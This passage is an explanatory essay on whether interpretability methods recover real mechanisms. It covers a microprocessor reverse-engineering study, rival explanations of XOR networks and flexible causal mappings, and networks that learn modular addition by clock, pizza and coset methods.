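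They first analysed the wiring, using an algorithm they had designed for maps of brain connections. It sorted the transistors around three registers into types by their connections. One type stored digits, two mostly turned 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s, and another controlled the movement of data between the registers and a shared data line. In an earlier paper, *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), they had presented this as a success because computer architects would recognise the types. By 2017 they called it only "superficially impressive". The chip has one physical type of transistor, and the sorting left them far from understanding how it processes information.

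The wiring map did make the simulation possible. But a copy that merely runs the chip's games is mimicry in Marr's sense.

Jonas and Kording next lesioned the transistors one at a time, forcing each to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture. The lesion had no effect for 1,565 transistors and stopped every game for 1,560. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games, and 186 for only one.

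A neuroscientist might conclude that those 186 transistors are specialized for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". As Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out, the chip's design doesn't reserve any transistors for particular programs. Suppose a transistor matters only for one kind of subtraction, and Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that does this subtraction before drawing its first picture. Of the three games, damaging the transistor would stop only Donkey Kong, but it would also stop any other program that subtracts in this way. The psychologist Richard Gregory made a similar point in 1961. Removing a resistor may make a radio howl, but that doesn't mean the resistor's function is to suppress howling.

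Physiologists often describe a neuron by what it responds to most strongly, so Jonas and Kording did the same for transistors. They counted each switch from off to on as a spike, and compared the rate of spikes with the brightness of the latest dot on the screen. A few transistors spiked much more often at a certain brightness. None of the five they presented has a direct role in setting the brightness, and the pattern probably arose because the transistors were more active at some stages of the game.

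Several other methods gave results that looked like those from real brains. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms, but these were only by-products of its work. Another method tests whether one region's past activity helps to predict another's. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic, but for Pitfall it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers.

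Finally, Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns. Some closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal that switches between reading from memory and writing to it. The clock and this signal are real features of the chip, but Jonas and Kording recognised them by comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew, and biologists have no such list for a brain.

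### Replies to the chip study

Starting a game uses many of the chip's functions at once, and Jonas and Kording acknowledged that the lesions could have been more meaningful if they had made the chip repeat a single arithmetic operation. They suggested that simpler, custom-written programs might make this possible on the chip in future, but noted that biologists can't yet do the same with an animal. They also said they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. The study is therefore strong evidence against using these methods on complicated behaviour without a hypothesis about the parts, but much weaker evidence against mechanism-first work in general.

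*The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) concludes that the chip study had enough data but lacked a prior theory of which structures do which jobs. *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, by Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues, goes further. Published a month after the chip study, it cites that study and Marr's remark about feathers to argue that researchers should analyse behaviour carefully before looking at neurons.

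But the games would also have misled someone who started from behaviour. A close study of Donkey Kong would reveal rules about ladders and barrels, which belong to the program on the cartridge, and the same chip can run a word processor. The chip's own problem is to carry out whatever instructions it receives, and a researcher might not discover that from three games. Researchers who start from the problem a system solves have to identify the right one, so Krakauer and colleagues' advice helps only if the behaviour under study is what the system is for.

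Jonas and Kording saw little reason to expect any of their methods to be more meaningful on brains than on the chip, though some people doubt that the chip can teach us much about brains. They accepted that a large mammal's brain is far more specialised than a processor, which suggests that lesions could be more informative in brains.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, blamed the practice of removing one part at a time. Imagine a boat with two pumps, either of which can keep it afloat. Removing either pump changes nothing, so a study of single lesions would conclude that neither matters. Fakhar and Hilgetag's remedy is the Shapley value, which economists use to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members:

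φ_i = average over all orderings of [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here v is how well the system performs with only the listed parts working, and S is the set of parts that come before part i in the ordering. If a floating boat counts as 100 and a sunk one as 0, whichever pump comes first adds 100 and the other adds nothing. Each pump comes first in half the orderings, so each gets 50.

Fakhar and Hilgetag removed parts of a small network that an evolutionary algorithm had shaped to play Space Invaders. The intact network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a person. Removing neuron 0 and all 11 of its connections hardly affected the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than cutting any other connection. A Shapley value analysis resolved the conflict by ranking neuron 0 as the most important neuron and attributing its importance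 to that same connection. The neuron inhibits itself through this connection, and without that inhibition it presumably does more harm than if it were missing.

This is a real improvement, but N parts have 2^N combinations, so even for this network the researchers had to sample 1,000 orderings. A ranking also doesn't show what a part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's internal workings to find out about the self-inhibition. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), another response to the chip study, defines reverse engineering as a summary that is both faithful to the computation and concise. Even a complete table of lesions doesn't meet this definition, because it records damage without summarising the computation.

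### Two ways to search a network

Unlike Jonas and Kording, people who study trained networks can choose inputs that exercise a single ability, or train a network to do only one thing. One job of the chip's adder is a convenient example. When it adds two binary digits, the last digit of the sum is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or".

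In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) sort the methods for explaining a network into two strategies. In *where-then-what*, researchers first look for a circuit that can do the task without the rest of the network, then interpret its units. In *what-then-where*, they first propose an algorithm, then look for places in the network that could hold its intermediate results. Where-then-what is clearly mechanism-first. What-then-where starts from Marr's middle level, the algorithm, and is partly problem-first because proposing an algorithm requires thinking about the problem.

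Each strategy has its own score. For where-then-what it is the circuit error, the share of inputs for which the circuit and the whole network give different answers:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) · Σ [S(x) = g(x)]

S(x) is the circuit's answer to input x, g(x) is the network's, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. The sum runs over n inputs.

What-then-where uses interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For example, the XOR algorithm "A or B, but not both" computes two intermediate results, "A or B" and "both". With inputs 1 and 0, it gives 1. If we overwrite "both" with its value for inputs 1 and 1, the algorithm gives 0 instead. To test whether a network works the same way, a researcher feeds it 1 and 1 and records the activation of the unit that supposedly holds "both". She then feeds it 1 and 0, replaces that unit's activation with the recorded one, and checks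 whether the output changes to 0. The IIA is the share of such swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are 16 pairs to try.

This experiment is much better than breaking a transistor because the researcher predicts a particular wrong answer in advance. Even a perfect score may not settle how the network works.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of XOR

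Méloux and colleagues tested whether a network's behavior has only one mechanistic explanation. They trained a network with two inputs, two layers of three units each and one output to compute XOR. It was small enough for them to list every possible circuit, and 85 had a circuit error of zero. They then listed every way to label a circuit's units as logic gates that was consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of about 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also tried the what-then-where approach, which starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. They tested only two algorithms and found 159 ways to place one or the other in the network with perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

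A second network that they trained on XOR shows how two explanations can conflict. One of its perfect circuits has two units in each layer, and Méloux and colleagues list 24 consistent interpretations of it. Call the units in its second layer P and Q. The boundaries that the interpretations draw between 0 and 1 reveal the order of each unit's activations:

| Inputs | Activation of P | Activation of Q | Correct output |
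|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | middle | middle | 0 |
| One 0 and one 1 | lowest | highest | 1 |
| Both 1 | highest | lowest | 0 |

On one interpretation, P counts as "on" at its middle and highest levels, so it detects that the inputs are the same. The output is the opposite of P, and Q has no effect on it. On a rival interpretation, Q counts as "on" only at its highest level, so it detects that the inputs differ. The output copies Q, and P has no effect on it. Both interpretations get every answer right and fit every activation, but they differ on which unit determines the output.

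A single swap would show that at least one of the two explanations is wrong. The test would run the network on inputs 1 and 0 but set P to the level it has when both inputs are 1. The output would change to 0 if it is the opposite of P, and stay at 1 if it copies Q. The two explanations count as equally good only because the consistency check is limited to activations that occur in normal running. Both could also be wrong, because the output may depend on a weighted sum of P and Q.

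Many of the rival explanations probably also arise because each unit has to be described as a logic gate. In the same circuit, the activations of both first-layer units fall as more of the inputs are 1. Treating such a unit as a gate means choosing a threshold for its activation, and two thresholds are possible, each giving a different gate. There is only one description if you say instead that the unit roughly counts the 1s.

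Interventions rule out some explanations but can leave more than one. In this second network, Méloux and colleagues tried 56 formulas for XOR, and four had perfect IIA, with 12 placements in total. Two of the four, "at least one input is 1, but not both" and "it is false that both inputs are 1 or neither is", are the same rule in different words. Some of the other differences matter more. For the first of these formulas, "A or B" can be placed in either of two first-layer units with a perfect score. Perhaps the output depends on both units, in which case a better explanation would combine the two.

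The problem gets worse as networks grow. When Méloux and colleagues increased each layer from two units to five, the typical number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the number of perfect placements from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one interpretation, and choosing the simplest circuit didn't leave just one explanation.

Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of competing explanations, though the effect levelled off after four gates. A network trained on more tasks has less spare capacity, so large language models might allow fewer competing explanations than these small networks. But a bigger network, trained to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, had 3,209 perfect circuits in its last few layers alone.

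### Mappings that find any algorithm

In those tests, each intermediate result had to correspond to particular units. Larger networks often spread information across many units, so researchers look for directions instead. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, introduced a widely used method for this. A learning procedure finds a mapping from the activations to a new set of coordinates. The researchers then swap one or more of these coordinates and map the result back to activations. Geiger and colleagues stress that whether a network implements an algorithm always depends on the chosen alignment between the two.

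Geiger and colleagues allowed only linear mappings, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that without this limit, any network that performs a task can be aligned perfectly with any algorithm for that task, under fairly mild conditions. The main conditions are that each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

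If the activations identify the input, a flexible enough mapping can compute the algorithm's intermediate result at that point and store it in a coordinate. After a swap, the mapping only has to produce activations that make the rest of the network output the algorithm's answer. The mapping therefore carries out the whole algorithm, while the network supplies a code for its inputs and a way of producing outputs.

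The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a version of this problem in 1988, when he argued that any ordinary object implements any simple computation if we may choose the mapping freely. David Chalmers and others replied that a real implementation must also behave correctly in circumstances that didn't occur. Interchange interventions test for this, but Sutter and colleagues found that even these tests aren't enough to establish a real implementation when the mapping is unrestricted.

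The theorem guarantees only that a suitable mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train one. They used sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The algorithm they tested has one intermediate result, the order in which the names appear, and picks the name that hasn't been repeated. They ran the test on Pythia, a family of language models whose developers have published copies from many stages of training.

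With a flexible mapping, the algorithm aligned perfectly with Pythia models that had random weights. These models had learned nothing, so they can't have contained a method for choosing names. An untrained network therefore serves as a control. If a method "finds" an algorithm in it, the same finding in a trained network is no evidence that training put the algorithm there.

Linear mappings did much better on this control. In the largest model Sutter and colleagues tested, these mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their score rose roughly as the model learned the task. This suggests that linear mappings pick up something the model uses. But Sutter and colleagues have no formal argument for preferring them, and there is evidence that networks store some information in ways that no linear mapping can read. Sometimes a linear mapping also scored higher than the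 model's own accuracy, so it may have been doing part of the task itself. Sutter and colleagues call the choice of mapping a dilemma, because a restricted mapping may miss structure in the model and an unrestricted one finds structure that the model doesn't have.

Another of their experiments suggests a partial solution. The flexible mapping did badly when the test sentences used names that were absent from its training sentences. It had apparently learned what to do with particular names rather than a procedure that works for any name. A researcher who always tests on unfamiliar material and on an untrained network will catch many false explanations.

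### Networks built around a known circuit

Testing a method on an untrained network can show that it finds structure where nothing has been learned. To check whether a method finds the correct mechanisms, researchers need networks whose workings they already know, as with the chip. The program Tracr translates a short algorithm directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. But most of the resulting weights are zero, which makes the network easy to read and quite unlike a trained one.

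Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, started from such algorithms and trained new networks to carry them out in a specified way. During training they swapped activations and penalised the network whenever its response differed from the algorithm's. Networks trained only this way reached an IIA of 100%, yet parts outside the intended circuit still affected their answers. IIA tests only the parts included in an explanation, so it can't detect the influence of other parts.

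The team therefore added a training penalty that applied whenever swapping activations outside the circuit changed the answer. This confined the computation to the circuit, and the weights still looked much like those of an ordinary trained network. The collection has 86 small transformers, each trained to implement one known circuit.

Gupta and colleagues then ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of them. ACDC, which tests connections one at a time by intervention, was clearly better than three of the others. Edge attribution patching is a faster method that estimates the effect of each intervention from the slopes used in training. Its original version did poorly, but an improved version did about as well as ACDC. Earlier comparisons relied largely on circuits that people had found by hand, and had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and one of the methods it beat here. A circuit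 found by hand may not be the true one, so a method that finds a different circuit may be right.

The benchmark may have put methods that rely on slopes at a disadvantage, because training the networks to perfection made their slopes very small. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, parts outside the circuit had some effect, so the circuits may not be quite as clean as intended. The networks are also tiny, and each does only one job. Gupta and colleagues argue that this makes the benchmark a minimum standard, since a method that can't find the circuit here is unlikely to find one in a large language model.

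These scores measure only how well a method locates a circuit, and a person still has to work out what the circuit does. On the chip, too, the wiring algorithm picked out sensible groups of transistors, but Jonas and Kording needed the original design to tell what the groups were for.

### Whether one explanation is enough

Méloux and colleagues ask whether people should expect a unique explanation. Physicists can describe the same pendulum with Lagrange's equations or Hamilton's, which look different but predict the same motion. On a pragmatic view, an explanation of a network is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues argued roughly this when they defended Geiger's method. Critics had warned that its interventions can activate normally dormant pathways and so misrepresent how the network works. Wu and colleagues replied, in part,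 that the resulting explanations still support prediction and control.

The physics comparison is a weaker argument for tolerating rival explanations than it seems. Physicists can translate between the two sets of equations, so no experiment could decide between them. The rival accounts of P and Q can't be translated this way, because they predict different results for the same swap. If two explanations agree about every possible intervention, they probably differ only in wording, and keeping both does no harm. Calling both valid when they disagree only delays an experiment that somebody could run.

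Several of the perfect scores also showed less than they appeared to. A circuit error of zero shows that a circuit can do the job alone, not that the network relies on it. Two circuits can both pass if one backs up the other. A perfect IIA shows that the named parts respond as they should, but it doesn't rule out contributions from other parts. Gupta and colleagues' stricter test checks for those, and Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a justification for whatever an explanation leaves out. Stricter tests should remove many of the 45,543 interpretations, though nobody has shown that only one would remain. People have also proposed rival accounts of a larger, much more closely studied network that learned addition with remainders.

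How much the leftover ambiguity matters depends on what someone wants to know. All 45,543 interpretations are the same at the computational level, where the network computes XOR. A user who gives it only 0s and 1s can predict every output from a four-line table and ignore the mechanism. The interpretations differ in the algorithm they describe, which matters when an input is 0.5 or when someone deletes a unit. A language model receives unfamiliar inputs all the time, and no table can list its answers in advance.

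## One small network explained several ways: addition with remainders

Modular addition, or addition with remainders, works like arithmetic on a clock face. Three hours after ten o'clock it is one o'clock, because 10 + 3 = 13, and dividing 13 by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. In general, the task is to add two whole numbers a and b, each between 0 and p − 1, and give the remainder after dividing by p. Researchers have analyzed networks trained on this task more thoroughly than almost any others. If they can ever work up from a network's parts to an explanation at Marr's computational level, they should be able to do so here.

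Interest in the task began in 2022, when Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks could get all their training examples right, keep failing on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in a one-layer transformer with p = 113. They trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible input pairs. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%. Memorised answers can't explain that rise, so the network must have acquired a general method.

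### Adding angles

The network represents each number as an angle, whereas a person would add the numbers and subtract p if the total was p or more. If the numbers 0 to p − 1 are evenly spaced around a circle, a is at the angle 2πa/p, and adding the angles for a and b wraps around at p automatically. The numbers can also go around the circle k times, which puts a at 2πka/p. We call k the frequency and write w for 2πk/p below.

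The network has a sine and a cosine for each input, and it can combine them using two rules from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

It then gives every possible answer c a score:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))·cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))·sin(wc)

The values cos(wc) and sin(wc) don't depend on the input, so they can be fixed weights in the last layer. The score is 1 if a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer, and (when p is prime) it is lower for every other c. Finally, the network adds up the scores for a few frequencies:

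score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p), with the sum running over the chosen values of k.

Take p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5. The total is 8, so the right answer is 1.

| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 3 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 4 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
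| 6 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |

With k = 1 alone, the answer 1 scores about 0.38 higher than the runners-up. With both frequencies, its lead grows to about 1.60, because the answers that come closest at one frequency score poorly at the other. Combining frequencies matters more when p is large. With p = 113, any single frequency gives a lead of only about 0.0015. The five frequencies in Nanda and colleagues' network would give a lead of about 2.4 if they were weighted equally.

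### Waves in the weights

Nanda and colleagues found this method by examining the trained weights. The network begins with a table that turns each input number into 128 values. When the researchers applied a Fourier transform down the table's columns, only six of the 56 possible frequencies had significant size. Later layers used just five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The weights leading from the network's 512 units to its scores consisted almost entirely of sines and cosines at the same five frequencies. The formula above, with a fitted weight for each frequency, accounted for 95% of the variation in the scores.

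They then removed individual frequencies from the network's scores. Removing any one of the five made the network much worse, while removing everything except those five cut its already tiny penalty by 70%. The five frequencies correspond to ten directions in the units' activity, a sine and a cosine for each. Keeping only those directions halved the penalty, and removing them made the network do worse than random guessing.

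So the cleaned-up formula performs the task better than the network it describes. This counts against calling the explanation mimicry, since a mere copy would have reproduced the network's noise too. Leaving out the noise also means the formula can't predict the network's occasional near misses, but these are few because the network gets almost everything right.

The explanation also made sense of grokking. Throughout training, Nanda and colleagues measured the network's performance with only the five frequencies, and its performance on the training pairs without them. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Between then and about pass 9,400, it relied on them more and more, though its accuracy on new pairs hardly changed. The memorised answers faded and the accuracy jumped only after that. The training included weight decay,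 a penalty on large weights, and computing with the waves takes smaller weights than storing the memorised answers. Without weight decay or some similar pressure, the networks didn't grok.

The network's answers improved suddenly, but progress inside it was gradual. Even so, Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the sudden improvement would come.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how Vikrant Varma and colleagues built on this account by explaining grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a general one. Memorising more examples takes larger weights, but the weights needed for the general method don't grow with the number of examples. From this theory, they correctly predicted that a network which had grokked would return to memorising if its training continued on too few examples, a behaviour nobody had seen before.

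The waves may form very early. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes networks trained on data with so many wrong answers that they got only 0.40% of problems right. The researchers read off where each unit's waves began and built idealised networks from those positions, which got 95.8% right. They conclude that grokking sharpens an algorithm that was already there. But the researchers supplied the idealised form, so some of the accuracy may have come from that form, much as a flexible enough mapping can do the task in place of the network.

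### Clocks and pizzas

Nanda and colleagues didn't explain how the network's layer of units computes the products in the trigonometric rules. Units add up their inputs, so they can't easily multiply two of them. A transformer can also multiply in its attention step, which controls how much information each position takes from the others. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard transformer with one whose attention was fixed, so that it couldn't multiply there. Both learned the task with p = 59, but apparently in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* calls the standard transformer's method, described above, the clock and the other method the pizza.

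The pizza method uses the point halfway between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies towards 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 o'clock. 10 and 6 also add up to 4 o'clock, and their midpoint lies on the same line through the centre but on the opposite side, towards 8. Every total has its own line, so the network can identify the total from the line. It has to ignore which side the midpoint is on, but this only requires an absolute value, which ordinary units can easily compute.

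The method has trouble with 11 and 5. They also make 4, but they are directly opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle and lies on every line at once. The same weakness shows up in the formula for the scores:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a−b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p)

With p = 7, the sums 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all leave a remainder of 1. With k = 1, the clock gives the right answer a lead of 0.38 for all three sums, while the pizza gives it leads of 0.38, 0.23 and 0.08, respectively.

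Zhong and colleagues tested this by keeping only one circle (one frequency) in each network. The pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, but the clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. With one circle left, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the pizza network's scores, while the clock formula accounted for only 75%. When they trained networks with different amounts of attention, they found a fairly sharp switch from pizzas to clocks as attention increased.

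They also found that many networks did neither. Only about a third of their one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones, arranged the numbers in clean circles.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out what the layer of units does in a pizza network. Each unit contributes the area of a thin rectangle, and together the rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

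∫ max(0, cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π.

The "max" is the units' usual rule of replacing negative totals with zero, and φ is an angle that differs from unit to unit. The right side is the clock's score for c. In the network studied most closely, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the exact area. So the network doesn't need to multiply a's wave by b's, because many units that each add and cut off at zero have the same effect.

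They also found that, oddly, the clock formula fitted the pizza network's complete scores better than the pizza formula did, accounting for 98% of the variation against 86%. Most units carried a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This second wave helps most when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle, where the pizza method is weakest.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argued that clocks and pizzas are the same. They trained hundreds of networks and looked at the signals arriving at the first layer of units. In both designs these signals formed a flat disc, as midpoints do. They found the same disc in a clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They concluded that the clock circuit is possible in theory but doesn't occur naturally.

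Their proof assumes that each unit receives the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, which is very nearly but not exactly true. Zhong and colleagues had also found real differences between the two designs' scores, and a shared first layer doesn't remove them. Still, nobody in this dispute challenges the circles at the start or the cosines at the end, only the steps in between. Unlike many of the rival accounts of XOR, these accounts made different predictions that people then tested, and the tests have improved the explanation.

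### Shuffled cards and the Chinese remainder theorem

Researchers had a similar dispute about networks that combine shuffles. Five cards can be shuffled into 120 orders. The network gets two shuffles and has to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order. Mathematicians call this a group operation, and modular addition is another.

In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks solve such tasks by representing each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, so this generalises the clock. *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), by Dashiell Stander and colleagues, argued that the networks instead use cosets, which are sets of shuffles such as the 24 that move the top card to third place or the 24 that move the second card to the top. Only six shuffles are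 in both of these sets, so knowing a few cosets that contain the answer is enough to identify it.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) tried to unify all these accounts with the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first fact limits it to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, which are called cosets. The theorem guarantees exactly one number in this range for each pair of remainders, because 7 and 13 have no common factor and 7 × 13 = 91.

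This can't work exactly when p is a prime such as 59 or 113, because a prime has no factors except 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues therefore introduced approximate cosets, sets of numbers that are close together on the circle for some frequency. With p = 7 and k = 1, the neighbours of 1 are 0 and 2. With k = 2, the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3, so the neighbours of 1 are 4 and 5. The sets {0, 1, 2} and {4, 1, 5} have only 1 in common, and 1 is the right answer to 3 + 5. Each set contains the three highest-scoring answers in one of the two columns of the table above.

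They trained transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers, under many settings. Single waves fitted the first-layer units very closely, and replacing the units with these waves mostly left the networks' accuracy unchanged. Their theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of p. Their theorem implies that, with p = 113, six randomly chosen frequencies have at least a 90% chance of giving the right answer a lead of more than a tenth of its score. In networks trained with many values of p, the number of frequencies did grow roughly logarithmically. With p = 66, which has exact cosets, the networks favoured the frequencies that produce them.

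These predictions are the strongest part of the case. The unification is less impressive because the definition of an approximate coset is so broad. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that any unit whose response is a wave meets it. Clocks and pizzas both consist of waves, so both qualify almost automatically. The link with shuffles is also partly conjecture, since the researchers didn't test the many groups that lie between the two cases.

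McCracken and colleagues say their account is at Marr's computational level. I would place it at the algorithmic level, because narrowing down an answer with overlapping sets is only one way to add numbers.

### Why training finds waves

Waves suit modular addition because of a symmetry in the problem. If a goes up by 1, so does the answer, wrapping around at p. A wave shifted by one step is the same wave with a different starting point, so a network that computes with waves can treat every number the same way. Mathematicians knew that waves suit this problem long before anyone trained a network.

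Depen Morwani and colleagues offered a reason why training might produce waves, based on the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the runner-up. A network can increase its margin by making all its weights larger, so they compared networks whose weights have the same total size. As McCracken and colleagues describe the result, the largest margin comes from a network in which each unit carries a wave of one frequency and all the possible frequencies appear. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, note that the proof covers networks with one layer of units that square their inputs, and that it extends to other group operations. Training favors a larger margin and weight decay discourages large weights, so together they should push a network toward this arrangement of waves.

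The example with p = 7 shows why using every frequency helps. If k = 3 is added to the other two frequencies, the right answer scores 3 and every wrong answer scores exactly −0.5, so the right answer leads every wrong one by 3.5.

But Nanda and colleagues' network used only five of its 56 frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that one-layer networks do learn all the frequencies if they receive the numbers directly. If the network has a trainable table at the start, or extra layers, it learns only a few. McCracken and colleagues don't know why. So margins help explain why networks use waves, but not why the best-known networks use so few.

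A theorem about the best possible network also doesn't describe how training reaches it. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the finished method, which combines contributions from different frequencies, much like votes, to pick the answer. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that existing theory of this kind describes the weights as waves from the outset, which presupposes that waves are relevant to the task. It asks why training on examples produces waves at all.

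### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

With so many accounts of the same networks, researchers wanted a way to grade them. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed using explanations to prove how accurate a network is. Anyone can prove a small network's accuracy by running it on every possible input, but this takes a lot of computation and doesn't require understanding how the network works. Someone who understands the mechanism should be able to prove nearly the same accuracy with far less computation.

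They tried this on 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with about 16.8 million possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times as much for each step up, and copy whichever number gets the most. Because of how these networks combine their inputs, a network that is right on every sequence with at most three different numbers must be right on all the others too, which leaves far fewer sequences to check. A still shorter proof treats all the numbers much smaller than the largest alike and assumes the worst about them.

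| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |

The guarantee gets weaker as the proof gets shorter, but less so for networks that match the explanation more closely. A serious obstacle for Gross and colleagues was that a proof has to assume that anything unexplained in the weights does as much harm as possible. Small errors that cancel out in practice can then add up in the proof, so that it guarantees almost nothing.

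Yip and colleagues applied the idea to modular addition. They used their rectangles to bound the error of the layer of units without running it on every pair of numbers. The guaranteed limit was 48% to 70%, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They say the gap exists because they don't fully understand how the errors of neighbouring rectangles cancel.

Compact proofs gave more decisive results about shuffles. Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and combined the two into a new explanation. The matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had noticed rearrange a small, fixed set of arrows among themselves, much as the shuffles rearrange cards. Using this structure, Wu and colleagues proved that 45% of their networks were at least 95% accurate, three times faster than by running every input. Neither earlier explanation gave them a useful guarantee. The proof method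 never overstates a network's accuracy, even if the explanation is wrong, so a false explanation doesn't help the proof.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) points out that compact proofs can grade a mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, however it was found. They are therefore a good check on an explanation's brevity and its predictions about new inputs. A weak guarantee is harder to interpret, because the fault may lie in how the mathematician adds up errors, not in the explanation. A proof that a network is accurate also doesn't explain why its method suits the problem. Gross and colleagues' shortest proofs, for example, don't depend on knowing why anyone would want the largest of four numbers.

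### Comparing networks without explaining them

If two networks work the same way, explaining one explains both. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) introduces a way to test whether two networks share a method without having to explain either one. The test makes variants of a network by changing parts that don't affect its answers, so the variants should still use the same method. It then checks whether the network's internal activity is more like that of its own variants than like that of the other network. If the two networks share a method, neither should be reliably closer, and the score is near 1. If a network's own variants are always closer, the score is 0.

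To calibrate the test, they wrote six programs that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. Four sort the list first, and two count to find duplicates. They made 100 networks from each program. Pairs of networks from the same program scored high, pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. They also applied the test to language models completing sentences that end with one of two names. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 and Pythia models use different circuits for this. The average score was 0.13 between the two families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them.

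For the language models, Sun and Toneva relied on those earlier studies to know which parts they could safely change, so somebody still had to find the circuits first. They didn't try the test on modular addition. The result for clocks and pizzas might depend on which layer they compared, since the two designs look almost identical in the first layer and less alike in their scores.

### What the weights contributed

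A network could do modular addition by using waves, by memorising a table, or by adding and then subtracting p, and nobody could have worked out from the definition alone which method it would use. The waves surprised Nanda and colleagues, so the decisive clue came from the weights.

The researchers could use the clue because they already knew what the network computed and had two centuries of Fourier analysis to draw on. The reader of the made-up network for the Fourier transform had the same advantage, but the researchers had to find the method in a network that nobody had designed to be easy to understand.

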